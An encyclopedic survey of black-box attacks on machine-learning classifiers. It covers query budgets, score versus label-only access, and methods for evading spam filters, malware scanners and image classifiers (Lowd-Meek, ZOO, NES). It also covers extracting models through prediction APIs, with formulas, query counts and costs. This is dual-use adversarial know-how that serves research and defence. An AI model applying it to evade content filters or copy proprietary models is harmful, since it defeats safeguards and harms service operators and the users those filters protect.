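# Query budgets and score or label access in black-box attacks on machine learning

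## What a black-box attacker sees and what a query is

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see its parameters (the numbers set by training) or compute anything from them. Most customers of a commercial model have this kind of access, through an application programming interface (API) over the internet. Researchers call each exchange of one input and one output a query. They rank black-box attackers by how much each output reveals and how many queries the attacker may send.

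In model extraction, attackers use this access to try to recover the model's parameters or train a copy of it, and in membership inference they try to find out whether a given record was in its training data. But much of the research is about attackers who want the model to give a wrong answer, and the basic vocabulary comes from that work.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier computes a confidence score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. The scores are often probabilities that add up to one, though some services return scores that do not. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which the classifier divides into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the set of points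 where the predicted label changes and the two highest scores are equal.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this boundary runs very close to ordinary pictures. They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign that label. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a changed image that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every changed image "ostrich". They called these changed images adversarial examples.

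Random noise causes far fewer errors than crafted changes, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made the classifier wrong every time. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the classifier was still right about half the time.

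The reason is the number of pixels, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Take a simple linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With invented figures of m = 0.01 and ε = 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, the sum grows by 6. If the attacker instead chooses each direction by coin toss, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.015.

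The attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel's value. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, can get these directions from the gradient, a list of how strongly the model's error responds to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples from a single gradient computation. A black-box attacker has no gradient and has to infer the directions from the model's answers or from another model.

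Papers usually fix in advance the largest change that still counts as slight, called the perturbation bound and written ε. A common version requires that no pixel value change by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues justified such a bound by the precision of the input. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel cannot record differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to them. In practice the bound is a convention and varies widely. In a well-known demonstration on photographs, they used 0.007, the smallest storable step on that network's internal scale. For handwritten digits they allowed 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, reasoning that people can still read such digits. A looser bound makes the attack easier, so query counts from two papers are comparable only if their bounds are too. Some papers set no bound and report how small a change the attack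 had reached when it stopped.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes targeted attacks as strictly harder. An untargeted attack is enough to get a picture past a filter with only two classes, "allowed" and "forbidden", because there is only one wrong class. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to take them for a particular employee needs a targeted attack.

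### Three levels of output

Suppose an attacker sends a photograph of a cat to a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, and the classifier computes the scores 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The attacker changes a few pixels slightly and sends the photograph again. The scores are now 0.66, 0.29 and 0.05. What the attacker learns from these two queries depends on how much of each result the service returns.

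| Access | First answer | Second answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | cat 0.70, dog 0.25, fox 0.05 | cat 0.66, dog 0.29, fox 0.05 | Cat has lost 0.04, all of it to dog |
| Top-k, with k = 1 | cat 0.70 | cat 0.66 | Cat has lost 0.04, to an unknown class |
| Label-only | cat | cat | The label has not changed |

Under score-based access, each answer includes the confidence for all classes. Under top-k access, it includes the confidence for only the k most likely classes. Under label-only access, it is just the predicted class. Papers also call label-only access "decision-based" or "hard-label". Ilyas and colleagues use "label-only" a little more widely, to include a ranked list of labels without confidences.

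The score-based attacker and the top-k attacker both see that the change helped, and can make another like it. A common way to track progress is the margin between the score of the true class and the highest score of any other class. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes this measure in a study of how to protect classifiers. Here the margin has fallen from 0.45 to 0.37, and an untargeted attack succeeds once it drops below zero. If every later change also reduced the margin by 0.08 (real classifiers are less regular), the label would flip at the sixth change, counting this one.

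The label-only attacker would see "cat" five times before seeing "dog". The first answer would also have been "cat" if the first change had gone in the wrong direction and raised the score for cat to 0.74. The label helps the attacker tell a good change from a bad one only near the decision boundary, where small changes flip it. Attacks of this type therefore often begin with an image that the model already misclassifies and work back towards the original.

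Top-k access falls between the two. How much less useful it is than full score-based access depends on the attacker's aim and the number of classes. An attacker who wants the classifier to answer "fox" gets no score for fox from the top-1 answers above. With only two classes whose probabilities add up to one, the attacker can calculate one score from the other, so top-1 access is as good as full score-based access.

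Researchers have disagreed about which of these levels is realistic. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that attackers can rarely obtain confidence scores in real applications, and gave autonomous cars as an example. A year later Ilyas and colleagues found commercial services at every level. Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a probability, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for some of the top classes, and Google Photos attached labels with no scores. Both accounts can be right, since an outsider can observe only how a car behaves, while a developer who pays for image recognition may well want the scores. The level of access depends on the service, and the operator can change it.

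### The query budget

The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attacker is assumed to be able to make. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) writes the budget as Q and lets the attacker choose each query based on earlier answers. An attack fails if the budget runs out before the attacker finds an adversarial example within the perturbation bound, so a success rate means little without the query budget.

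A single step of an attack can take many queries. Ilyas and colleagues estimate the missing gradient by sending the model a batch of slightly different images and comparing the scores, then use the estimate to move the image once. If each batch has 50 images, a budget of 10,000 queries allows 200 steps.

In most papers the budget is just a number of queries, but it represents resources an attacker might run short of, such as money and time. In 2018, Clarifai's detector cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a customer's first 2,500, and Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million-query attack would cost $2,400. Time can run short because a service may answer slowly or cap the number of requests. At one answer per second, a million queries take more than eleven days.

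Querying the model also carries a risk of detection, because the queries of an interactive attack tend to look alike. *Blacklight* (2020) observes that nearly all of them are small alterations of one harmless input, and proposes a defence based on this similarity. An operator who keeps a record of queries may notice thousands of near-copies of the same photograph. Money and time grow roughly in proportion to the number of queries, but the risk of detection depends on what the queries look like and who is checking, and it can also depend on the model's answer. If the model filters forbidden content, a query that it classifies as forbidden may get the attacker's account closed, while a query that it lets through costs only the usual fee. A budget that counts every query as one unit does not reflect this difference.

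### Interactive and transfer attacks

The attacks described so far are interactive, because the attacker uses the target's answers to adjust the next query. In a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to the parameters of another model, the surrogate, and uses its gradient to craft an adversarial example. The attacker then submits the finished image to the target in the hope that it will work there too. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the example. Such an attack fits any query budget, and the operator has no series of near-copies to find.

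Transfer is possible because different models often make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues crafted adversarial digits against each of six small networks and tried them on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair, and the highest mostly came from digits crafted against the networks that needed the largest changes to fool. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a similarly wide range, with a few percent to almost 100% of examples transferring, depending on the two models and the data. Targeted attacks transfer less well. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports earlier experiments in which examples made to cause any error transferred easily, but examples made to produce a chosen wrong label rarely produced that label on another model.

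A transfer attack therefore saves queries but gives up feedback. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks, like black-box attacks in general, are not guaranteed to succeed on the target. An interactive attacker can keep improving an unsuccessful image while the budget lasts, but a pure transfer attacker learns whether the image works only by submitting it, and by then the attempt may already have harmed the attacker.

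Many attacks combine the two methods. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker queries the target to label a training set, trains a surrogate on those labels, and attacks the surrogate. The attacker needs these queries to build the surrogate, and can then use it to attack any number of images.

### Two separate scales

The level of output and the query budget are separate measures of an attacker's strength, since a service can restrict one much more than the other. A paid service might return a score for every class but allow each customer only a few hundred requests a day. A mail provider's spam filter gives only a verdict, yet anyone with a mailbox there can send themselves large numbers of test messages. The survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, treats the two separately and mentions an encrypted model running on the attacker's own hardware as a case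 with no query limit.

The number of queries and the detail in each response are separate limits, but an attacker can use more queries to make up for less detail. Suppose a label-only attacker wants an image near a decision boundary to be classified as "dog". The attacker can send a hundred randomly altered copies and count how many are labeled "dog", then change the image and repeat the test. If the count rises from 8 to 12, the change probably helped, although with counts this small the difference may also be chance. This gives the attacker a rough score from labels alone, but it takes 200 queries, while a score-based attacker needs only two. Ilyas and colleagues built their label-only attack on this principle.

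Hiding the scores may therefore not stop an attack, but only increase the number of queries it needs. How much this protects a model depends on how hard the extra queries are to make in practice, and so on whether the query budgets that papers assume are realistic given the prices, rate limits, monitoring and penalties of real services.

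## The first query counts, 2005 to 2016

Researchers were counting attackers' queries well before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images in 2013, starting with attacks on spam filters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much a spammer could learn about a filter by sending messages to a test account behind it and noting which ones it blocked. Earlier work had assumed the spammer knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their spammer has label-only access, with two possible labels, "spam" and "legitimate".

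### The cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek called the spammer's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The spammer has an ideal message, the one that would sell the most, but the filter blocks it. Changing the message makes it less effective, so each change carries a penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty is one unit for each word added or disguised. The spammer also starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The task is to find the passing message with the lowest penalty, or at least one whose penalty is within a fixed factor of the minimum. The spammer does not have to learn how the rest of the filter works.

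If 1,000 words can each be present or absent, a spammer would need 2^1000 queries to try every possible message, a number with more than 300 digits. Lowd and Meek therefore required a method that needs only a polynomial number of queries, meaning the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If it grows with the square of the number of words, doubling the vocabulary quadruples the number of queries, while in an exhaustive search adding just one word doubles it.

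No such method exists for some filters. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that lets through only two messages. A spammer who knows the less desirable one can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. For other filters, the requirement can still allow a very large number of queries. The largest vocabulary in their experiments had 23,000 words, so a limit equal to the square of the vocabulary size would allow 529 million queries.

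Lowd and Meek's main results are about linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous quantities, the spammer can measure each weight by changing one feature until the verdict flips. Words that are either present or absent cannot be adjusted gradually, and Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is then NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

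They avoided this problem by not trying to learn all the weights. Their algorithm starts with the legitimate message and works back towards the ideal one. It undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the filter still lets the result through. They proved that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of word changes needed to pass the filter.

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had sorted by hand. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, two standard ways of setting the weights. The simulated spammer could change only words from a given list, and Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list.

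| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Median queries | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 |

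More than half of the messages the algorithm found had a cost no more than 17% above the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy, where the algorithm never found two messages that differed in a single feature and got opposite labels.

At one test message per second, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter with the full dictionary would take three days, and the longest would take 75 days. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries. They asked what an attacker could learn if test queries were prohibitively expensive, though they did not put a price on a query. They also asked whether the knowledge would still be useful after the operator retrained the filter. If the operator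 retrains every week, a three-day attack may be useful, but a 75-day attack probably will not be.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear filters. A convex-inducing classifier divides all possible inputs into two sets, at least one of which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, as are anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. Reconstructing a curved boundary is hard in general, so Nelson and colleagues searched directly for an input that passes with little change from the one the attacker wants to use. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that their algorithms come close to the smallest possible change, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features and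 the precision required.

### The same problem in watermarking

Engineers working on digital watermarks had faced this problem in the 1990s. A watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in a picture, recording or film to identify its owner. A detector, such as one in a media player that enforces copyright, reports whether the pattern is present. An attacker with access to the detector can keep changing a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark, while trying to keep it looking good.

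Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, showed that attacking a watermark detector is mathematically the same task as evading a classifier, since both attackers look for the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary. Watermark research concentrated on yes-or-no answers because a detector usually doesn't need to return more. According to Quiring and colleagues, researchers in the two fields had unknowingly developed similar attacks and defences in parallel.

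Sensitivity attacks infer a watermark from a detector's answers. The earliest paper on them that El Choubassi and Moulin cite in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* is by Cox and Linnartz, from 1997. El Choubassi and Moulin also calculate that an attacker who needs L measurements, and makes each one by a search of K steps, needs K × L queries. Each step of a binary search halves the remaining interval, so the precision doubles with each query. Further steps stop helping once the error is smaller than the noise in the attacker's measurements.

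These attacks also worked in practice. The organisers of the first BOWS contest invited people worldwide to remove the watermark from a set of images with as little damage as possible. Westfeld describes two successful approaches, one of them a specialised sensitivity attack.

### Malware with and without scores

An attacker who changes a malware file has to make sure it still works. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang et al., 2017) describes an attacker who wants to email a malicious PDF past a provider's scanner. The attacker has one tool that changes the file and another that runs it in isolation to check whether it still does harm. That check takes computing time but uses no queries to the scanner.

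Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) had studied attacks on PDF malware classifiers that return a score, which the attacker can use to choose which of two rejected variants to develop further. In the setting Dang and colleagues studied, the attacker sees only whether the scanner accepts or rejects the file, and has to build a measure of progress from those decisions, as in the example of the hundred altered images and their labels.

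### Copying a model from its scores

An attacker who wants to evade a classifier needs only one input that gets past it, while model extraction aims for a copy that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) considered extraction the harder task, but showed that the services of the time made it possible with few queries. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers train a model on their own data and query it over the internet, and all four returned precise confidence scores.

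Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers with two classes, shows why scores help so much. With 10 features, the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b

It then converts z into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the score the customer sees. The attacker can reverse this step, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = z. Each scored query therefore gives a linear equation in 11 unknowns, the 10 weights and the constant. Eleven queries with suitably different inputs give 11 equations, and solving them recovers the whole model.

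The attacker might first set all features to zero. If the score is 0.269, then z and the constant are both −1. If setting the first feature to 1 then raises the score to 0.731, z has risen to 1, so the first weight is 2. Nine more queries, one for each remaining feature, complete the copy. The attacker can choose all 11 inputs in advance and send them in one batch.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker has to look for points on the decision boundary, where z = 0. The attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels, queries the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Finding ten suitably chosen boundary points therefore takes about 100 queries, plus a few to find the starting inputs.

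These points determine the boundary, but not how steeply the scores change on either side of it. A model with a single feature, a weight of 2 and a constant of −1 changes its label at x = 0.5, and so does one with a weight of 20 and a constant of −10. At x = 1, however, the first gives a score of 0.73 and the second a score above 0.9999. Both models give the same label for every input, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell them apart. An attacker who only wants to predict the labels does not need to distinguish them.

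Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regression models trained on several public data sets. With access to scores, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested. Google's minimum price for access to another customer's model was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so even the largest of these attacks would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the size of the model, not on the amount of training data.

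### Queries and prices on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models on two live services, but only ones they had trained in their own accounts. The copies they extracted matched the originals on every input they tested.

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time | Query fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Circles (synthetic) | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
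| Amazon | Logistic regression | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult income | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the model's owner |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | Set by the model's owner |

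Most of the time went on waiting for answers, about a tenth of a second each on Amazon and half a second on BigML.

Decision trees required another method because they have no equations to solve. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions, such as whether a loan is above a certain amount, until the input reaches an endpoint with a fixed label and score. The score often identifies the endpoint, so Tramèr and colleagues varied one feature at a time and watched for a change of score, which showed that the input had taken a different path. BigML also answered queries with some features left blank, which helped the researchers follow the tree down from its first question. For a tree trained on tax data, this reduced the attack from 101,057 queries to 29,609.

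A customer who expected to make more than 1,150 predictions with the credit model would have saved money by copying it first. A copy can also save queries in other attacks. An earlier attack on a face-recognition model needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one person's recognisable face, or around 800,000 for all 40 people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own machine.

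Neural networks took more queries because they have more parameters. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries that returned scores were enough to produce a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Later researchers extracted neural networks using only labels, and also extracted parts of commercial language models.

### The cost of losing the scores

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the extraction of the two-class logistic regression models with labels only, using the method Lowd and Meek devised for linear filters with continuous features. This took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as with scores. The factor in the worked example above is only nine, partly because the example uses lower precision. A score with 16 significant digits, as Amazon returned, can hold about 53 bits of information, compared with at most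 one bit for a two-class label.

An attacker who accepted an imperfect copy could save more than half of these queries. The attacker trains a copy on the labels collected so far, queries the inputs for which the copy's predictions are least certain, and trains it again, a method Tramèr and colleagues call adaptive retraining. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. The method also worked when the service itself converted the customer's raw data into features, a step that defeats Lowd and Meek's method. For logistic regression with more than two classes, the label-only attack took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most, about 100 times as many as the attack with scores.

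Hiding the scores would have made extraction of these simple models much less efficient, but extraction would still have been cheap. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 2,050 queries cost about 20 cents and 65,000 cost $6.50. At a tenth of a second per answer, even 65,000 queries would take less than two hours.

### A surrogate trained on labels

At the same time, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, copied models only to produce adversarial examples, so their copies could be much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues put the agreement between these copies and their targets at about 80%, which was enough for many of the adversarial examples to transfer.

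The attacker trains a first surrogate on a small set of inputs labelled by the target, then uses the surrogate's gradients to move each input in a direction that will make the next labels informative. The attacker adds the moved inputs to the set, has the target label them and trains a new surrogate. Only the surrogate needs gradients, so the target can be a decision tree or another model without them, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The same review reports that the attack also worked on a neural network that recognises German traffic signs.

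Every round doubles the set, so an attack with n starting inputs and ρ rounds takes n × 2^ρ queries. Starting from 100 inputs, three rounds take 800 queries and nine rounds take 51,200. To stay within a service's quota, *Transferability in Machine Learning* proposes to stop doubling after σ rounds and add κ randomly selected new inputs in each later round. The total is then n × 2^σ + κ × (ρ − σ). If the nine-round attack on 100 starting inputs stops doubling after three rounds and adds 400 inputs in each of the other six, it takes 3,200 queries.

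The random selection makes the surrogate somewhat less accurate, but Papernot and colleagues more than offset this loss by changing how far they moved the inputs from round to round. Without random selection, this change raised the agreement between a neural-network surrogate and its target after nine rounds from 78% to 89%.

After 800 queries to train the surrogate, the attack had a success rate of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. At the prices that Tramèr and colleagues list, those queries would have cost about 8 cents on Amazon and 40 cents on Google. The attack used no scores, so a service could not have stopped it by hiding them.

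## Attacks that read confidence scores, 2017 to 2020

Surrogate attacks worked on handwritten digits and traffic signs, but photographs were harder. The usual test for photographs is ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) considered surrogates impractical for ImageNet because the surrogate would have to be a large network trained on a huge number of labelled inputs. They instead used the target's confidence scores to estimate its gradient directly.

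### One pixel value at a time

ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function's input using only the function's values, without access to its gradient. The attacker combines the scores into a single number, f, and tries to make it smaller. For an untargeted attack, f is the margin on a logarithmic scale, which is the logarithm of the true class's score minus the logarithm of the highest other score. Chen and colleagues used logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the confidence, which hides changes in the other scores.

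To measure how f responds to pixel value number i, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h and sends the image, then lowers it by h and sends it again:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)) / 2h

Here x is the image, and eᵢ is a change of one unit in value i alone. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, which is possible when the researcher runs the network and can feed it exact decimals. The smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is about 0.004, so an attacker who has to upload such files must use a larger h.

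The ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Estimating one full gradient at two queries per value takes 536,406 queries. An attack that improves the image step by step can need hundreds of gradients, and one hundred would take more than 53 million queries.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work by changing the image before they had the whole gradient. Their method, coordinate descent, picks 128 values at random, estimates the gradient for them with 256 queries, adjusts them and then picks another 128. They also cut the number of adjustable values to 3,072. The attacker searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarges it to 299 by 299 and adds it to the photograph, which keeps all its detail. If that is not enough, the attacker moves on to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, and spends most of the queries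 on the parts of the picture where the changes have been largest so far.

Untargeted attacks using only the coarse pattern succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs. Chen and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,500 rounds, or 192,000 measurements, fewer than the number of values in the image. Each measurement took two queries, so the limit was 384,000 queries per attack. They set no bound on the perturbations, which were on average about three times as large as those of a white-box attack, though still hard to see.

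Chen and colleagues tried their targeted attack on Inception-v3 with only one photograph, a bagel that had survived the untargeted attack. The target was "grand piano", which the network had given a confidence of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, when the confidence in "bagel" had fallen from 97% to about 0.6% and "grand piano" was just ahead of it. They chose a hard case on purpose, so this query count is weak evidence about a typical targeted attack. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) puts ZOO's average on ImageNet at over two million queries.

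In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, ZOO succeeded 96.8% of the time, while the better of two surrogate attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time. But ZOO had a much larger query budget. The surrogate started from 150 images and doubled them five times, using about 4,800 queries for all its attacks together. ZOO could use 256,000 queries in one run on one image, and it made up to nine runs.

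### Many pixels at once

Ilyas and colleagues estimated the gradient with fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in random directions. They took this approach from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising a quantity without its gradient.

Let F(x) be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of the target class. The attacker adds random noise σδ to the image, where δ contains one number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is small. Now consider the average score over all such noisy images:

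J(x) = ∫ F(θ) π(θ|x) dθ

Here θ is a noisy image and π(θ|x) is its probability density. If σ is small, J is nearly the same as F, so the gradient of J will do in place of the gradient of F. Only π depends on x, and ∇π = π ∇log π. For normally distributed noise, ∇log π = (θ − x)/σ² = δ/σ. Therefore:

∇J(x) = (1/σ) × average of F(x + σδ) δ

The right-hand side contains only scores, which the attacker can query, and noise, which the attacker chose. To make the estimate steadier, Ilyas and colleagues used each δ twice, once added and once subtracted. With m such pairs, the estimate is:

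ĝ = (1/m) Σ [(F(x + σδᵢ) − F(x − σδᵢ)) / 2σ] δᵢ

This resembles the ZOO formula, with a random direction in place of a single pixel. The fraction is the slope of F along δᵢ, and multiplying it by δᵢ distributes that slope across the pixels in proportion to how far each one moved.

In an example with a two-pixel image, the score is F = 0.5 + 0.3x₁ − 0.1x₂, so the true gradient is (0.3, −0.1). The attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5), with σ = 0.1 and the direction (1, 0.5). The attacker queries (0.6, 0.55), which scores 0.625, and (0.4, 0.45), which scores 0.575. The difference is 0.05, so the slope is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Multiplying it by the direction gives a gradient estimate of (0.25, 0.125).

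The second number has the wrong sign. Raising x₂ lowers the score, but the estimate attributes part of the increase to x₂ because it rose together with x₁. If the next direction is (0.5, −1), the slope is again 0.25 and the estimate is (0.125, −0.25). The average of the two estimates is (0.1875, −0.0625), which has exactly the right direction but is too short. Two perpendicular directions are enough to find the right direction here because there are only two pixels. Over many random pairs, the average approaches (0.3, −0.1) in length as well.

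This saves queries on large images, but not on two pixels, where ZOO would need only four. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate for all 268,203 values, about a ten-thousandth of the number needed for the full gradient. They then moved every value up or down by a fixed step, according to the sign of the estimate, and limited the change to each value to at most ε.

Twenty-five random directions give only a very rough estimate of a gradient with 268,203 values, but a later experiment in *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) helps explain why this can be enough. The attack took a single step, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's values and random signs for the rest. With ε = 0.05, it fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. An NES estimate is much less accurate, but the attacker takes hundreds of steps and makes a new estimate for each.

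### Three threat models and their counts

Ilyas and colleagues described three threat models, illustrated each with a commercial service, and tested an attack for each on Inception-v3. They gave each photograph a random target class and set ε to 0.05, a twentieth of the range from black to white.

| Threat model | Example service | What the attacker saw in the test | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
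|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | Clarifai's detector of indecent images | All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | Google Cloud Vision | The top class and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | Google Photos | The top class | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

"Query-limited" means that the attacker sees every score but must keep the number of queries low. Ilyas and colleagues tested these attacks with a loose limit of a million queries each and recorded how many each one took.

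At 50 queries per step, the median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 steps. Some images took far more. The first version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), gives a mean of 24,780 queries for a test with the same bound and success rate, more than twice the later median. An attacker who needs one particular image to work should budget for more than the median.

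The same version shows that a harder goal can require many more queries. For ten images, the researchers looked for changes that would still fool the classifier after the image was rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, as might happen when a printed picture is held in front of a camera. Even with ε at 0.1, this took an average of 3.78 million queries per image.

In the partial-information setting, the attacker cannot start from the original photograph, because the target class is not among the top answers and has no visible score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the target class, such as a photograph of a dog if the goal is to have a cat labeled "dog". The attack alternates between two steps. The first moves the picture as close to the cat as possible while keeping "dog" among the visible answers. The second uses the random-direction estimate to raise the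 score for "dog" again. The attack ends when the picture is within ε of the cat photograph and "dog" is the top answer. The Boundary Attack, a label-only attack from about the same time, also starts from an image that already gets a label the attacker wants and moves it toward the original.

When the attacker could see only the top score, the median query count rose from 11,550 to 49,624, a factor of 4.3. In the first version, where the attacker could see the top ten of the 1,000 probabilities, the mean rose from 24,780 to 104,342, a factor of 4.2. The method changed between versions, so the similarity of the two factors may be partly luck.

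With labels only, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing probability with a proxy score, which generalises the earlier example of counting "dog" labels among a hundred altered copies. If the service returns a ranked list of k labels, each copy gets k points minus the rank of the target class, and the proxy score is the average:

S(x) = average of (k − rank of the target class in x + noise)

When the service returns only one label, this comes down to the simple count.

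Each proxy score took 50 copies, so a gradient estimate that needs 50 scores needs 2,500 queries, and 2.7 million queries allow about 1,080 steps. The label-only median is 54 times the partial-information median, so the 50 copies account for nearly all of that increase. The label-only median is also about 230 times the full-score median. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, one image costs about $6,500 with labels only and about $28 with full scores. The ratio is specific to this method, though, and a better label-only attack would reduce it. The 90% success rate is the least certain of the three, because with 100 images it could easily be off by several percentage points.

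### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a real service, Google Cloud Vision, which recognised several thousand classes but published no list of them. It returned a varying number of labels, with confidence scores that did not behave like probabilities. The researchers took a photograph of skiers, which the service had labelled "skiing" among other things, and chose "dog" as the target. They started from a photograph of a dog and used the partial-information attack to turn it into a picture that looked like the skiers. The service labelled the final picture "dog" with a score of 91%, and still returned "snow" at 84%.

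They called this the first targeted attack on the service, and it showed that the method could work without true probabilities or a known list of classes. But one picture cannot give a success rate. Ilyas and colleagues did not report how many queries the attack took, and they set ε to 0.1, twice the bound in their ImageNet tests. The paper's first version also includes one untargeted example, again at 0.1, in which the service no longer recognised a rifle as any kind of gun. These two examples are not enough to estimate how many queries a typical attack on the service would need.

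### Using what the attacker already knows

By the end of 2017, the random-direction estimate seemed hard to improve on. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that it is nearly equivalent to least squares, the standard method for fitting unknown numbers to measurements, and that least squares is optimal in a precise sense when nothing is known about the gradient in advance. An attacker therefore needed some prior knowledge of the gradient to use fewer queries.

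*Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors* reported two properties of gradients that an attacker can use. The gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours, so the attacker can divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per tile. Using tiles of 10 by 10 pixels cuts the number of values to estimate by a factor of 100.

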